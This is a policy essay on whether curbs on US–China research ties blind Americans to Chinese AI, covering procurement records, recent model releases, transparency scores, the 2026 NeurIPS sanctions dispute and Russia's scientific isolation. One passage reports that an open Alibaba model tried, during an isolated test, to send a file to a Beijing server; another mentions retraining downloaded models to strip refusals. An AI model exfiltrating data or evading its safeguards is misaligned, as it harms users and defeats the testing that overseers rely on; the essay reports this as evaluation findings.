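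People who change jobs know things about their old employer's customers and plans that no paper would contain. Rules against joint projects don't stop them from moving, but visa policy and fear do, as the fall in Chinese doctoral students suggests. Simon and Wagner add that since 2018 more Chinese students and scholars have returned home from the United States than have gone there. Those who return take recent knowledge of American laboratories with them, while fewer people now bring knowledge from China to the United States. This knowledge soon goes out of date in such a fast-moving field, and an employment contract may forbid people to share it.

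A visit to a laboratory can reveal something that is not in any document. In November 2010, North Korean officials took the Stanford physicist Siegfried Hecker to a uranium-enrichment plant that foreigners had not seen before and told him that it held 2,000 centrifuges. But hosts decide what a visitor sees, and Hecker's hosts presumably wanted the news to travel. A visitor to an AI company would see much less than he did, because the computers may be in another province and programmers look much the same whatever they are working on.

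### Reading what China publishes

Armies have to tell suppliers what they want to buy, and they publish a surprising amount of this on public websites. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 purchasing records that the Chinese armed forces published in 2020. Autonomous vehicles were the largest category. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies rather than the big state-owned arms makers, and only 22 of the 273 suppliers appeared on American export-control or sanctions lists.

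The last figure is a problem for the policy of screening partners against lists, because the lists at the time missed more than nine in ten of the known suppliers. Three researchers at an American university established this remotely. Their colleagues Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, and found universities and young private firms among the winners.

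Plans are public too, at least in outline. The Chinese government's AI plan of July 2017 set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 and openly called for military-civil fusion in AI. American and European scholars published a full English translation within weeks. Patents are less useful in AI because patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after filing, and by then a language model may be two generations old.

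Reading public documents leaves obvious gaps. Secret contracts don't appear in public databases, and a notice that an army has ordered a target-recognition system is not evidence that the system works. Official plans describe only ambitions. The method also works only as long as Chinese authorities keep publishing. Still, joint research was never a good way to find out who was buying AI for the Chinese military, because a co-author with a defence contract has good reason not to mention it.

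Reading at this scale requires people who know both Chinese and the technology. In *China's STI Operations* (2021), William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, described a large Chinese state system for collecting and analysing foreign scientific literature, and argued that the United States had nothing comparable. If they are right, Americans could learn considerably more about Chinese AI by hiring translators and analysts, whatever happens to joint projects.

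### The argument that decoupling blinds the United States

Simon and Wagner believe that the loss is serious and falls mainly on the American side. They say Chinese scientists still learn from open American papers, while American scientists lose the "privileged collaborations" that used to show them Chinese advances early. They fear an eventual "technological surprise". For example, a Chinese breakthrough in automation could disrupt global supply chains before American firms know it exists. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, wrote that decoupling "is throttling US visibility into China's frontier work".

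Simon and Wagner's best examples come from sciences other than AI. Joint work on earthquakes improved warning systems and also let American researchers see how good China's data collection was. In materials science, it let American groups compare their techniques with Chinese ones. Both claims are plausible for fields that depend on instruments, furnaces and test sites. But Simon and Wagner do not measure what Americans knew before and after the ties weakened, and for the danger of surprise they cite a magazine column on aerospace. The Quincy Institute, which published both papers, campaigns for a less confrontational American foreign policy.

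Their own proposals also make a large exception. They sort research into green, yellow and red fields, and would keep red work classified or limited to Americans. The red fields come largely from the government's lists of critical technologies, and AI is on both the White House and Defense Department lists that they reproduce. Parts of AI might qualify for yellow, which allows guarded cooperation where a foreign country leads. But the scheme seems to prevent Americans and Chinese from working together in much of the field where visibility would matter most.

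The argument holds in AI only if Americans had partners close to the most advanced work and those partners showed them things they could not have learned otherwise. Outsiders can learn quite a lot without such partners, as two Chinese models from the autumn of 2026 illustrate.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 through its apps and its API, a paid connection that lets other people's software send requests to the model. In early November, Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where anyone could download them and run the model independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing its weights. Anyone can use the model through Alibaba's apps or its API, at $1.50 per million tokens of input (a token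 is a fragment of a word) (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

Outsiders can easily measure a model's capabilities without access to its weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on the day of the model's launch that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis had already scored it at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Governments can also run such tests. In July, three days before the earlier Kimi K3's weights became public, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their own test results for that model (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). In one test, the model had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3's overall score was 32.2%, while the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind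 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

A developer's own scores are a poor substitute for such tests. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba both published results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets a model practical tasks on a computer's command line. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Claude Opus 5.5 gets 66.4% and K3.1 Pro 65.7%. In the charts from Alibaba that Stan describes, Opus 5.5 gets 59.6 and Kimi 67.2. The American model therefore leads its Chinese rival by 0.7 points in Moonshot's results and trails it by 7.6 in Alibaba's. Results can differ without anyone cheating, because such scores depend on how long the tester lets a model think and on the software around it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot ran its own model at maximum effort while taking its competitors' scores from various sources.

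Public weights do help testers in other ways. A downloaded copy stays the same, whereas a company can change a model behind an API from one day to the next and can see the questions testers send. Testers can also run the copy on an isolated computer and watch what it does. The Canadian company Cohere reported in October that another open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried during such a test to send a file to a server in Beijing. That kind of test is impossible with Qwen4-Max, because everything a user types already goes to Alibaba. Testers with a copy can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which lets them find out what it could do without its safeguards.

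Weights also reveal some methods. They come with a configuration file that sets out the model's design, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) shows what outsiders can learn from such a file. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 104 billion at a time because it picks 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", for each token. The paper identifies this arrangement as an earlier Moonshot design enlarged 58 times and uses it to test a prediction that the researchers had made before K3 came out. Moonshot also wrote a paper on K3, which researchers elsewhere soon cited, for instance in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

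Outsiders know much less about K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with additional training. Maier found nothing in Moonshot's announcement about the training data, the amount of computing power or any design changes. Moonshot did disclose that it removed material on hacking from the training data before the release, which it says reduced the model's success rate at writing attacks from 90.5% to 81%. Outsiders can test the released model, but they cannot check this comparison because Moonshot has not released the unfiltered version or the test.

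Alibaba announced more about Qwen4-Max's design. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion at a time, down from 95 billion in its predecessor. Alibaba also said it redesigned three of the main components. Outsiders cannot verify these claims without the weights. They do have the weights of the predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba released in August, and Alibaba has promised to release smaller models from the new generation. Qwen3.8-Max was the first "Max" model with public weights, so the decision to close Qwen4-Max looks more like a return to Alibaba's usual practice than a response to anything the U.S. government did in 2026.

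Neither launch reveals who will use the models. Anyone can run K3.1 Pro on their own computers without telling Moonshot, so even the company may not know whether a Chinese military laboratory uses it. Alibaba can more easily tell who uses Qwen4-Max, since every request passes through its service, but it doesn't publish a list of users. Both companies announce their next release when it suits them and don't say what they plan after that.

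The professor's colleague at Harbin probably couldn't have filled these gaps, because he doesn't work at Moonshot or Alibaba and has no more access to their training data than she does.

### How little the companies disclose

American companies keep the same things secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 items that a company might disclose, from the size of its training data to its policy on deleting users' records. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects that use has. The items also include a company's largest government contracts and its plans for future models.

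The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several criteria stricter in 2025. The 2024 average was also unusually high because companies filled in reports for the researchers that year, releasing information they had never published before. In 2023, the index's first year, the average was 37. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing its training had taken, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

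Nationality makes a modest difference to the scores. Wan and colleagues' group averages imply about 30 for the two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and about 40 for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta, also American, scored about the same as the Chinese developers. The researchers had to search for the Chinese companies' disclosures themselves, while most of the other companies submitted reports, and those that did tended to score higher.

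DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta had all released the weights of their main models and still scored about 30. The index measures transparency by what a company discloses, and public weights satisfy only a few of its 100 items. But outsiders can use the weights to find out much that the company never wrote down. The weights don't contain the training data, however. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the full account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

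The most capable models are mostly closed. Mozilla found that the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index at the start of September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. It estimated that open models trail closed ones by a little over four months. That estimate covers only released models, so it leaves out those that companies are still testing or keeping for their own use. A foreigner could learn about those models only by joining the company or knowing someone there who would talk. University partnerships rarely gave that kind of access, so their loss can't explain much of what Americans don't know about the most advanced Chinese AI.

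### A surprise that was already in print

On 27 January 2025, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors had just noticed that the Chinese company DeepSeek could build a model close to the best American ones with apparently modest resources. This is about as near as AI has come to the "technological surprise" that Simon and Wagner fear. But a month earlier, DeepSeek had published the weights of the underlying model, V3, and a technical report on it in English. According to the report, the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million. Papers on the design had come out over the preceding year.

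The people DeepSeek surprised still had access to Chinese research, but they hadn't been reading it or hadn't believed it. American scientists likewise cited little Chinese work even when cooperation was at its height. Simon and Wagner could fairly answer that collaboration leads people to pay attention, since a researcher with a friend in Hangzhou is more likely to read research from there. That seems right, and it is probably their best argument as applied to AI, but it concerns how well Americans use public information, not whether they can get it.

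DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier experiments, salaries or chip purchases. Outsiders argued for months about how many chips the company had. A well-placed friend might also have cleared up some of what the report left out.

### What Flyorov noticed in 1942

Secrecy can itself be informative. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger, and they sent a short report to an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, but he was more struck that the leading American and British fission specialists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote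 to Stalin to say so.

He was right. American physicists had begun withholding papers on fission in 1940 so that Germany would not learn from them. A reader who knew the field could infer from the missing papers that the programme existed, but not how to make a bomb. The Soviet Union relied on spies to learn that. His letter may not have mattered much to the Soviet decision to start a programme, because Soviet intelligence had been getting secret British documents on the bomb since the previous autumn.

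Flyorov's inference can be written in terms of odds:

odds of a secret programme after the silence = odds before × P(silence | programme) / P(silence | no programme)

Suppose he had started by putting the chance of a secret programme at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that the probability of all the specialists falling silent was 0.9 with such a programme and 0.1 without one. Their silence would then multiply the odds by 9, to 9 to 4, raising the chance of a secret programme to 69%. These numbers are invented, and 0.1 may be too low, since many physicists had left their usual subjects for other war work such as radar. But fission was the most exciting topic in physics, and it was odd for all its leading researchers to drop it together.

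Silence is far less informative now than it was in 1942, because companies also stop publishing to protect their trade secrets. An AI company with a secret military contract is again 90% likely to stop publishing its methods, but one without such a contract might be 80% likely to do so. The ratio is then only 1.125, which raises a 20% suspicion to 22%.

University researchers' careers depend on publishing, so if they stop, that should still be some evidence that their work has become secret. Restrictions on cooperation weaken even this evidence. When a group at a Chinese university disappears from international conferences, it may have moved to secret work, or its members may have lost their foreign partners or their visas. Before 2018, the second explanation was much less likely.

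### The seismic stations of 1986

During the Cold War, American scientists could detect Soviet nuclear tests without any Soviet help, because a large underground explosion shakes instruments all over the world. They had more trouble working out how large an explosion had been. Seismologists estimate its yield Y, in kilotons, from its magnitude m with a formula of this kind:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The constants a and b depend on the rock. Common values are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for hard rock at the American test site in Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The two countries had agreed in 1974 to test nothing above 150 kilotons. A Soviet explosion of exactly that size has a magnitude of about 6.08, but the Nevada formula gives about 470 kilotons for that magnitude, which makes a legal test look like a gross violation. American officials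 knew they had to correct for the difference in geology but disagreed over how much, and the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviet Union of probable violations.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each other's test sites. American seismologists had instruments running in Kazakhstan by July, and stations around the Nevada site followed. The recordings showed that the rock near Semipalatinsk carries high-frequency vibrations unusually well. This supported a larger correction when estimating the yields of Soviet tests from seismic data, which lowered the estimates. It also meant that monitors could hope to detect much weaker explosions than opponents of a complete test ban had supposed. In 1988 each government directly measured the yield of an explosion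 at the other's test site.

This is the best historical support for Simon and Wagner's view, because joint work settled a question that distant observation could not. The Americans could already see the tests, and their partners gave them the means to interpret what they saw. Outsiders face a similar uncertainty about Chinese AI. They can measure how well a model performs but have to guess how much computing power went into it, and so how quickly its developer could build a better one. A partner who trained models on the same chips could narrow that guess considerably.

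But the seismic project differed from ordinary scientific cooperation. Its organisers designed it to answer a question about the other side's weapons, with the consent of a Soviet government that wanted a test ban and therefore wanted outsiders to be able to verify one. When Soviet testing resumed in 1987, the authorities still had the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. The project was privately funded, so a rule like NSF's would not have blocked it.

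## How China withdraws in response

American rules keep Americans from joint work with listed Chinese institutions. China has also withheld some of its own work by boycotting conferences, closing databases and keeping researchers at home. If China is retaliating, the United States could regain some access by lifting its restrictions, but it would gain much less if China would have withdrawn anyway.

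Retaliation usually follows soon after the measure that provoked it and ends when that measure ends. China's export controls on rare-earth metals are a fairly clear example. Beijing widened them in October 2025, ten days after Washington extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of companies already on it, and in November the two governments suspended both measures for a year. It is harder to tell whether China's limits on AI research are retaliation.

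### The NeurIPS dispute

The American foundation that runs the NeurIPS conference has to obey US sanctions law, but until 2026 it had never explicitly tied paper submissions to that law. On 23 March it published a handbook for that December's conference. The foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a Treasury Department search tool for the names of those organisations. The tool listed Huawei and SenseTime, so the conference appeared to have shut out researchers at both companies.

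But the tool covers several lists with very different consequences. Huawei and SenseTime are on one that bars Americans from trading shares in companies linked to China's military but does not stop anyone from reviewing those companies' papers. The foundation's legal duty concerned a stricter list, of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), with whom Americans may do almost no business. The professor's colleague at Harbin could have submitted a paper throughout, because his university is on the Commerce Department's list and the tool covers only the Treasury's lists.

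The China Computer Federation, the main society of Chinese computer scientists, responded on 25 March. *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (Zhan, 2026) reported that the Federation called on all its colleagues in China to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. The Federation also threatened to strike NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences if the organisers did not promptly correct their mistake. This threat was serious because many Chinese universities use the catalogue to decide who graduates and who gets promoted.

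Two days later, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the umbrella body for the country's scientific societies, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it was ending its funding for scholars to attend NeurIPS. The money would go instead to Chinese conferences, or to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars".

NeurIPS gave way the same day. In an apology on its website, NeurIPS (2026) blamed the link on a miscommunication with its lawyers and denied intending to go beyond what the law required. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only SDNs and their representatives and affiliates. It also mistakenly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department, so the lawyers may not have checked the final text of this version either.

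It is debatable whether the law requires even that much. In 2004 the sanctions office dropped a ruling that would have required journals to get its permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). But that decision dealt with whole countries, and it doesn't settle what a conference may do for an author the Treasury has sanctioned by name. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have said whether they had asked for an exemption.

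### What CAST kept in place

The Chinese press had reported CAST's statement by early afternoon on 27 March, when it was still the evening of 26 March in San Diego, where the foundation is based, so CAST had probably not seen the apology when it acted. But in April, The Wire China found that CAST still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements.

The refusal is narrower than most news reports suggested. CAST will not accept the papers as "representative achievements", the few works an applicant puts forward as their best, in applications for CAST's own projects. It will still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese national society, such as the Computer Federation, has fairly evaluated it. CAST funds some sought-after awards for young scientists, but most Chinese research grants in the basic sciences come from the National Natural Science Foundation, which the statement does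 not cover.

Its effect on researchers may have been much wider. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair (a senior reviewer) at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. A similar chilling effect followed the China Initiative. One nervous author can also stop a whole team from submitting, and another researcher, who was still undecided, said that his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and had different constraints.

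Some of the anger arose independently of Chinese officials. On 26 March, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a sanctioned institution, refused to review for the conference. Tan welcomed the correction the next day.

The Federation's boycott was plainly retaliation. It came two days after the handbook and had a stated condition, which NeurIPS met. The Federation seems to have dropped its threat. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, which gives the 2026 deadlines for the Federation's recommended conferences, lists NeurIPS in the top rank, though the page may be older than the dispute.

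The dispute seems to have given CAST an occasion to pursue a long-standing official aim of keeping good papers in China. In the weeks that followed, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those events could become more competitive, according to The Wire China. Xi Jinping had told scientists in 2016 to write their papers "on the soil of the motherland", and in 2020 the science ministry ruled that at least a third of the representative papers in its evaluations should normally come from Chinese journals.

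After an earlier dispute, by contrast, Chinese researchers kept publishing in great numbers with IEEE, a large American engineering society and journal publisher. IEEE had restricted Huawei researchers' participation in its work in 2019, then backed down after protests, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). By 2026 Chinese researchers had more leverage. The Association for Computing Machinery, another American society, told The Wire China that authors based in China had led 40% of the 40,000 articles it published in 2025.

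### Who came to NeurIPS

The deadline for papers was 6 May, less than six weeks after the apology. The conference's totals do not show that Chinese researchers stayed away in large numbers.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main-track papers accepted | 5,290 | 7,896 |
| Attendance | about 25,000 | about 35,000 |
| Places | San Diego and Mexico City | Sydney, Atlanta and Paris |

Sokolov and Kogan (2026) published the 2026 totals in *NeurIPS 2026* on 7 December, the day after the Sydney meeting opened, so the attendance figure is presumably an estimate. The earlier paper count is from NeurIPS (2025), and the earlier attendance figure is from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

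The number of papers at NeurIPS rose by 49% from 2025 to 2026, which rules out anything like a complete Chinese boycott. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers at the conference, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. If Chinese institutions wrote a third of the papers that year, which is probably too low an estimate, and all of them had stayed away in 2026, the rest of the world would have had to raise its total from about 3,500 to 7,896 in one year.

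However, a partial boycott could easily go unnoticed in these figures. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its 21,575 submissions in 2025. If a fifth of the Chinese groups had stayed away in 2026, the organisers could have filled the gap with papers they would otherwise have rejected. Attendance is no better a guide, because the conference added a third city and many Chinese researchers find it easier to get a visa for Australia than for the United States.

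ICML and ICLR, the two other leading machine-learning conferences, offer a rough comparison. ICML took submissions in January 2026, and its accepted papers nearly doubled, from about 3,260 in 2025 to 6,352. ICLR took submissions in autumn 2025, and its accepted papers grew by about 45% to 5,355. NeurIPS grew at a rate between these two, so this comparison doesn't show whether its growth was unusually low.

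A count by country would settle the matter, but none seems to have appeared by the time the conference opened. It would not be hard to produce, since Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) worked out the affiliations of all the authors at NeurIPS 2025 from OpenReview, the public website that handles the papers. Someone could do the same for 2026 and use a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the change in China's share at NeurIPS with the change at ICML, whose deadline fell before the dispute. At ICLR in April, mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contribution of the top 50 institutions, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Those papers also predate the dispute, so they provide a baseline but can't show the boycott's effect.

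Even a large boycott of one conference would probably do little to reduce what outsiders can see of Chinese AI research. A Chinese group that skips NeurIPS can post its paper online the same week and send it to ICLR in the autumn. Outsiders would lose the chance to question the authors in person, which has some value. They would lose more if the best Chinese work moved permanently to domestic conferences with proceedings in Chinese and no drafts online. That move would take years, and Chinese authors would lose many of their foreign readers.

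### Databases that foreigners can no longer search

In March 2023 the company behind CNKI, China's largest academic database, told universities abroad that from 1 April they would lose access to parts of it, including doctoral and master's theses, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. Journal articles stayed available. The company cited new rules on sending data out of the country.

Losing access to theses is a real setback for anyone studying Chinese military research. Students may describe in detail equipment and failed attempts that a journal would cut, and they often acknowledge the project that funded their work. The loss is small for studying the leading civilian AI models, because the companies that build them describe their methods, if at all, in English reports on the open internet.

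Good evidence suggests that this closure had domestic causes. China passed a Data Security Law in 2021, and in June 2022 the internet regulator opened a security review of CNKI, which it later fined for mishandling personal information. In March 2018, eight months before the China Initiative, the government had already ordered state-funded scientists to submit their data to their institutions before sharing it with a foreign journal.

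But American researchers may have hastened the closure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that Beijing had tightened foreign access to data partly because of reports by Washington think tanks, including CSET's research on the Chinese military's AI purchases. By this account, Beijing was responding to what foreigners had learned from public sources, and American restrictions on cooperation had little to do with it. This weakens the idea that analysts can replace research partners by reading public documents, because publishing their findings gives officials more reason to hide the documents. Officials have not hidden everything, though, and CSET's researchers could still find many military contract notices from 2023 and 2024.

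The security review and the think-tank reports fell in the same few years, so dates alone can't distinguish these explanations. The choice of what to close is more informative. A regulator worried about personal information would close records full of names and addresses, while one worried about American analysts would close the sources they had cited. Closing theses and yearbooks fits the second motive somewhat better, but a broad security law could cover them too.

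### Advice not to travel

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. People who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and say on their return whom they had met. According to the newspaper, officials feared that travellers would give away secrets, or that the Americans would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request in 2018.

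The first fear would exist without any American restriction. DeepSeek had astonished investors only weeks before, and governments tend to start guarding valuable secrets once they discover they have them. Many professors at Chinese state universities had already long needed permission to go abroad. The second fear is a response to American conduct, specifically an arrest rather than any rule about science.

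Commercial motives can also lead Beijing to keep AI experts from conferences abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents. Beijing has since stopped the founders from leaving the country, according to ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026), an automated news summary. If the report is right, officials were trying to keep the company in Chinese hands, and the loss of two potential conference speakers was a side effect.

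Knowing where researchers may travel could help identify the officials' motives. If officials mainly feared arrest, they would discourage trips to the United States and its close allies but allow travel to Brazil or Singapore, whereas if they mainly feared leaks, they would worry about any destination where foreign AI companies would be in the audience. The reported advice named the United States, which suggests that they mainly feared arrest, but nobody outside has seen the instructions.

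### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would require a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would not cover foreigners who use a model in China through a website, an app or an API, so outsiders could still measure what Chinese models can do.

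The draft also exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, much as American export rules exempt published research. As written, the Chinese controls would not restrict foreigners' access to anything they can already read or download.

New open-source exports would need a simplified licence, so a company might have to ask permission before publishing a new model's weights. Even if officials granted these licences quickly at first, they could slow down later. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This has not stopped major releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

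Chinese companies now have AI technology that foreigners want, and states commonly control the export of such technology. This explains the draft more simply than retaliation for American controls on AI chips, which date from October 2022. Four years is a long time to wait before retaliating, although Beijing has used its technology list to respond to American measures before. In August 2020, three weeks after President Trump ordered action against TikTok, it added the kind of algorithm that recommends videos, which gave it a say in any sale of the app. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the draft is to prevent misuse.

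The next round of trade talks may show which motive matters more. If Chinese negotiators offer to shelve the list in return for easier access to chips, as they shelved the rare-earth controls, the list was at least partly a bargaining tool. If they refuse to discuss it, or if the ministry denies licences to both Brazilian and American buyers, it is probably meant to protect Chinese technology.

### The Chinese government's account

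Chinese officials describe all this as a defence of open science against American politics. CAST accused NeurIPS of introducing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" and trampling on rules of cooperation that scholars had followed for centuries (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). A commentary CAST published the same day warned that scholars would reject any conference "tainted by political sycophancy", however prestigious.

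*Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress*, a response to the SIRA Act in the state's science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, argues that "national security" is mostly a name for American anxiety about Chinese competition. It says a break would hurt the United States, since 38% of the researchers at leading American AI institutions were educated at Chinese universities. China, by contrast, it says, "has always been open to international cooperation based on equality and mutual benefit". It also repeats Simon and Wagner's warning that Americans will lose sight of the frontiers of science.

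The newspaper's July article on the NSF letter, *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), makes a more careful legal argument. It notes that the lists behind NSF's ban serve other purposes and do not themselves prohibit joint research. That is accurate, but it doesn't show that NSF lacks the power to impose the ban, because an agency doesn't need the authority of export law to set conditions on its own grants. The article also predicts that universities will drop Chinese partners the policy doesn't cover, and Steptoe's advice to American universities suggests the same.

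Neither article mentions the theses that foreign universities lost access to in 2023 or the advice to stay out of the United States. The claim to have "always been open" is hard to reconcile with either, or with the data rules of March 2018, which came before most of the American measures that the newspaper complains about. The Chinese complaint about NeurIPS is much better founded, because for four days the San Diego foundation that runs the conference told researchers at Huawei that it could not consider their work, although American law did not require this.

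## Russia since 2022, where the break is nearly complete

American and Chinese scientists still write tens of thousands of papers together every year, but Russia's scientific ties with the West broke within months of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western institutions left, and the Russian state then closed many of the channels that remained. If losing foreign partners makes a country's research harder to see, or pushes its scientists into military work, both effects should be easiest to find in Russia. But Russia has also been fighting a large war, which can cause both effects by itself.

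### How the West left

Germany moved first, and its research ministry suspended institutional collaboration within 48 hours of the invasion, according to the Atlantic Council's *Sanctioning Putin’s Ukraine War*. The European Commission stopped paying Russian partners in its research programmes in March, and the European Union excluded Russian state bodies from them in April. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its 11-year partnership with Skolkovo, a Moscow technology hub where it had helped found a university called Skoltech. Other Western partners also left, and in 2022 Skoltech received 22 notices ending contracts, according to Olga Orlova's *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* (2026). Orlova runs T-invariant, a media outlet for Russian scientists at home and in exile that is strongly critical of the Kremlin.

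The US government acted later and more gently. On 11 June 2022 the White House science office said it would "wind down" research collaboration with Russia. The policy covered federally funded projects with institutions and people affiliated with the Russian government (Ambrose, 2022, *US Restricts Science Collaborations with Russia*). Projects that began before the invasion could be completed, and American universities could decide for themselves about work the government did not fund.

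In August 2022 the United States went further and imposed sanctions on Skoltech and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), two of Russia's main centres of AI research. Orlova writes that this made any cooperation with them illegal for American citizens. If the professor's co-author had worked at Skoltech instead of Harbin, the sanctions would probably have ended their joint work almost four years before NSF's letter, regardless of who funded it.

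More than 1,000 scientists from Russian institutions worked on experiments at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. In June 2022, CERN announced that it would not renew its cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired at the end of November 2024. The decision applied to institutions, so a Russian physicist who found a job at a German university could stay.

A few ties survive. Russia is still a member of the ITER fusion project in France, which has no procedure for expelling members. Russians and Americans still run the International Space Station together, and CERN kept a separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Western governments also left individual scientists free to talk to each other.

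About 15 large publishers also stopped selling to Russian institutions. The Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that the country had lost access to 97.5% of the world's subscription-based scientific literature. The loss must have hurt chemists badly, but it probably did little harm to AI researchers, because most papers in their field are free to read online.

### What the Russian state did

In the summer of 2022 the Federal Security Service (FSB) arrested Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist in Novosibirsk, on suspicion of treason. He was accused over a lecture he had given to Chinese students with an FSB officer in the audience, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Scientists in Russia*. Kolker had terminal cancer and died within days. A year later Anatoly Maslov, a 76-year-old specialist in hypersonic flight, went on trial on charges of passing secrets to China.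 His colleagues protested that he had only taken part in international conferences and projects.

Such trials are closed, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence. The arrests have continued. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026) reports the case of Maxim Kravchuk, an aerodynamics specialist. A news outlet in exile counted him as at least the seventh such scientist detained during the war. Orlova counts at least 40 scientists in detention, 14 of them charged with treason. The lower count seems to include only people who had worked for the defence industry.

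None of these named cases involves AI, but the rules that followed affect AI more directly. Since June 2025, a federal law has required FSB approval before foreigners can take part in research on listed subjects. Russia has also declared at least 18 Western universities, alliances and academic programmes "undesirable", including Stanford and Berkeley, two leading American centres of AI research. A Russian who works for one of them risks up to five years in prison. Under American rules, a scientist could lose a grant, or a university could face financial penalties, for much the same contacts.

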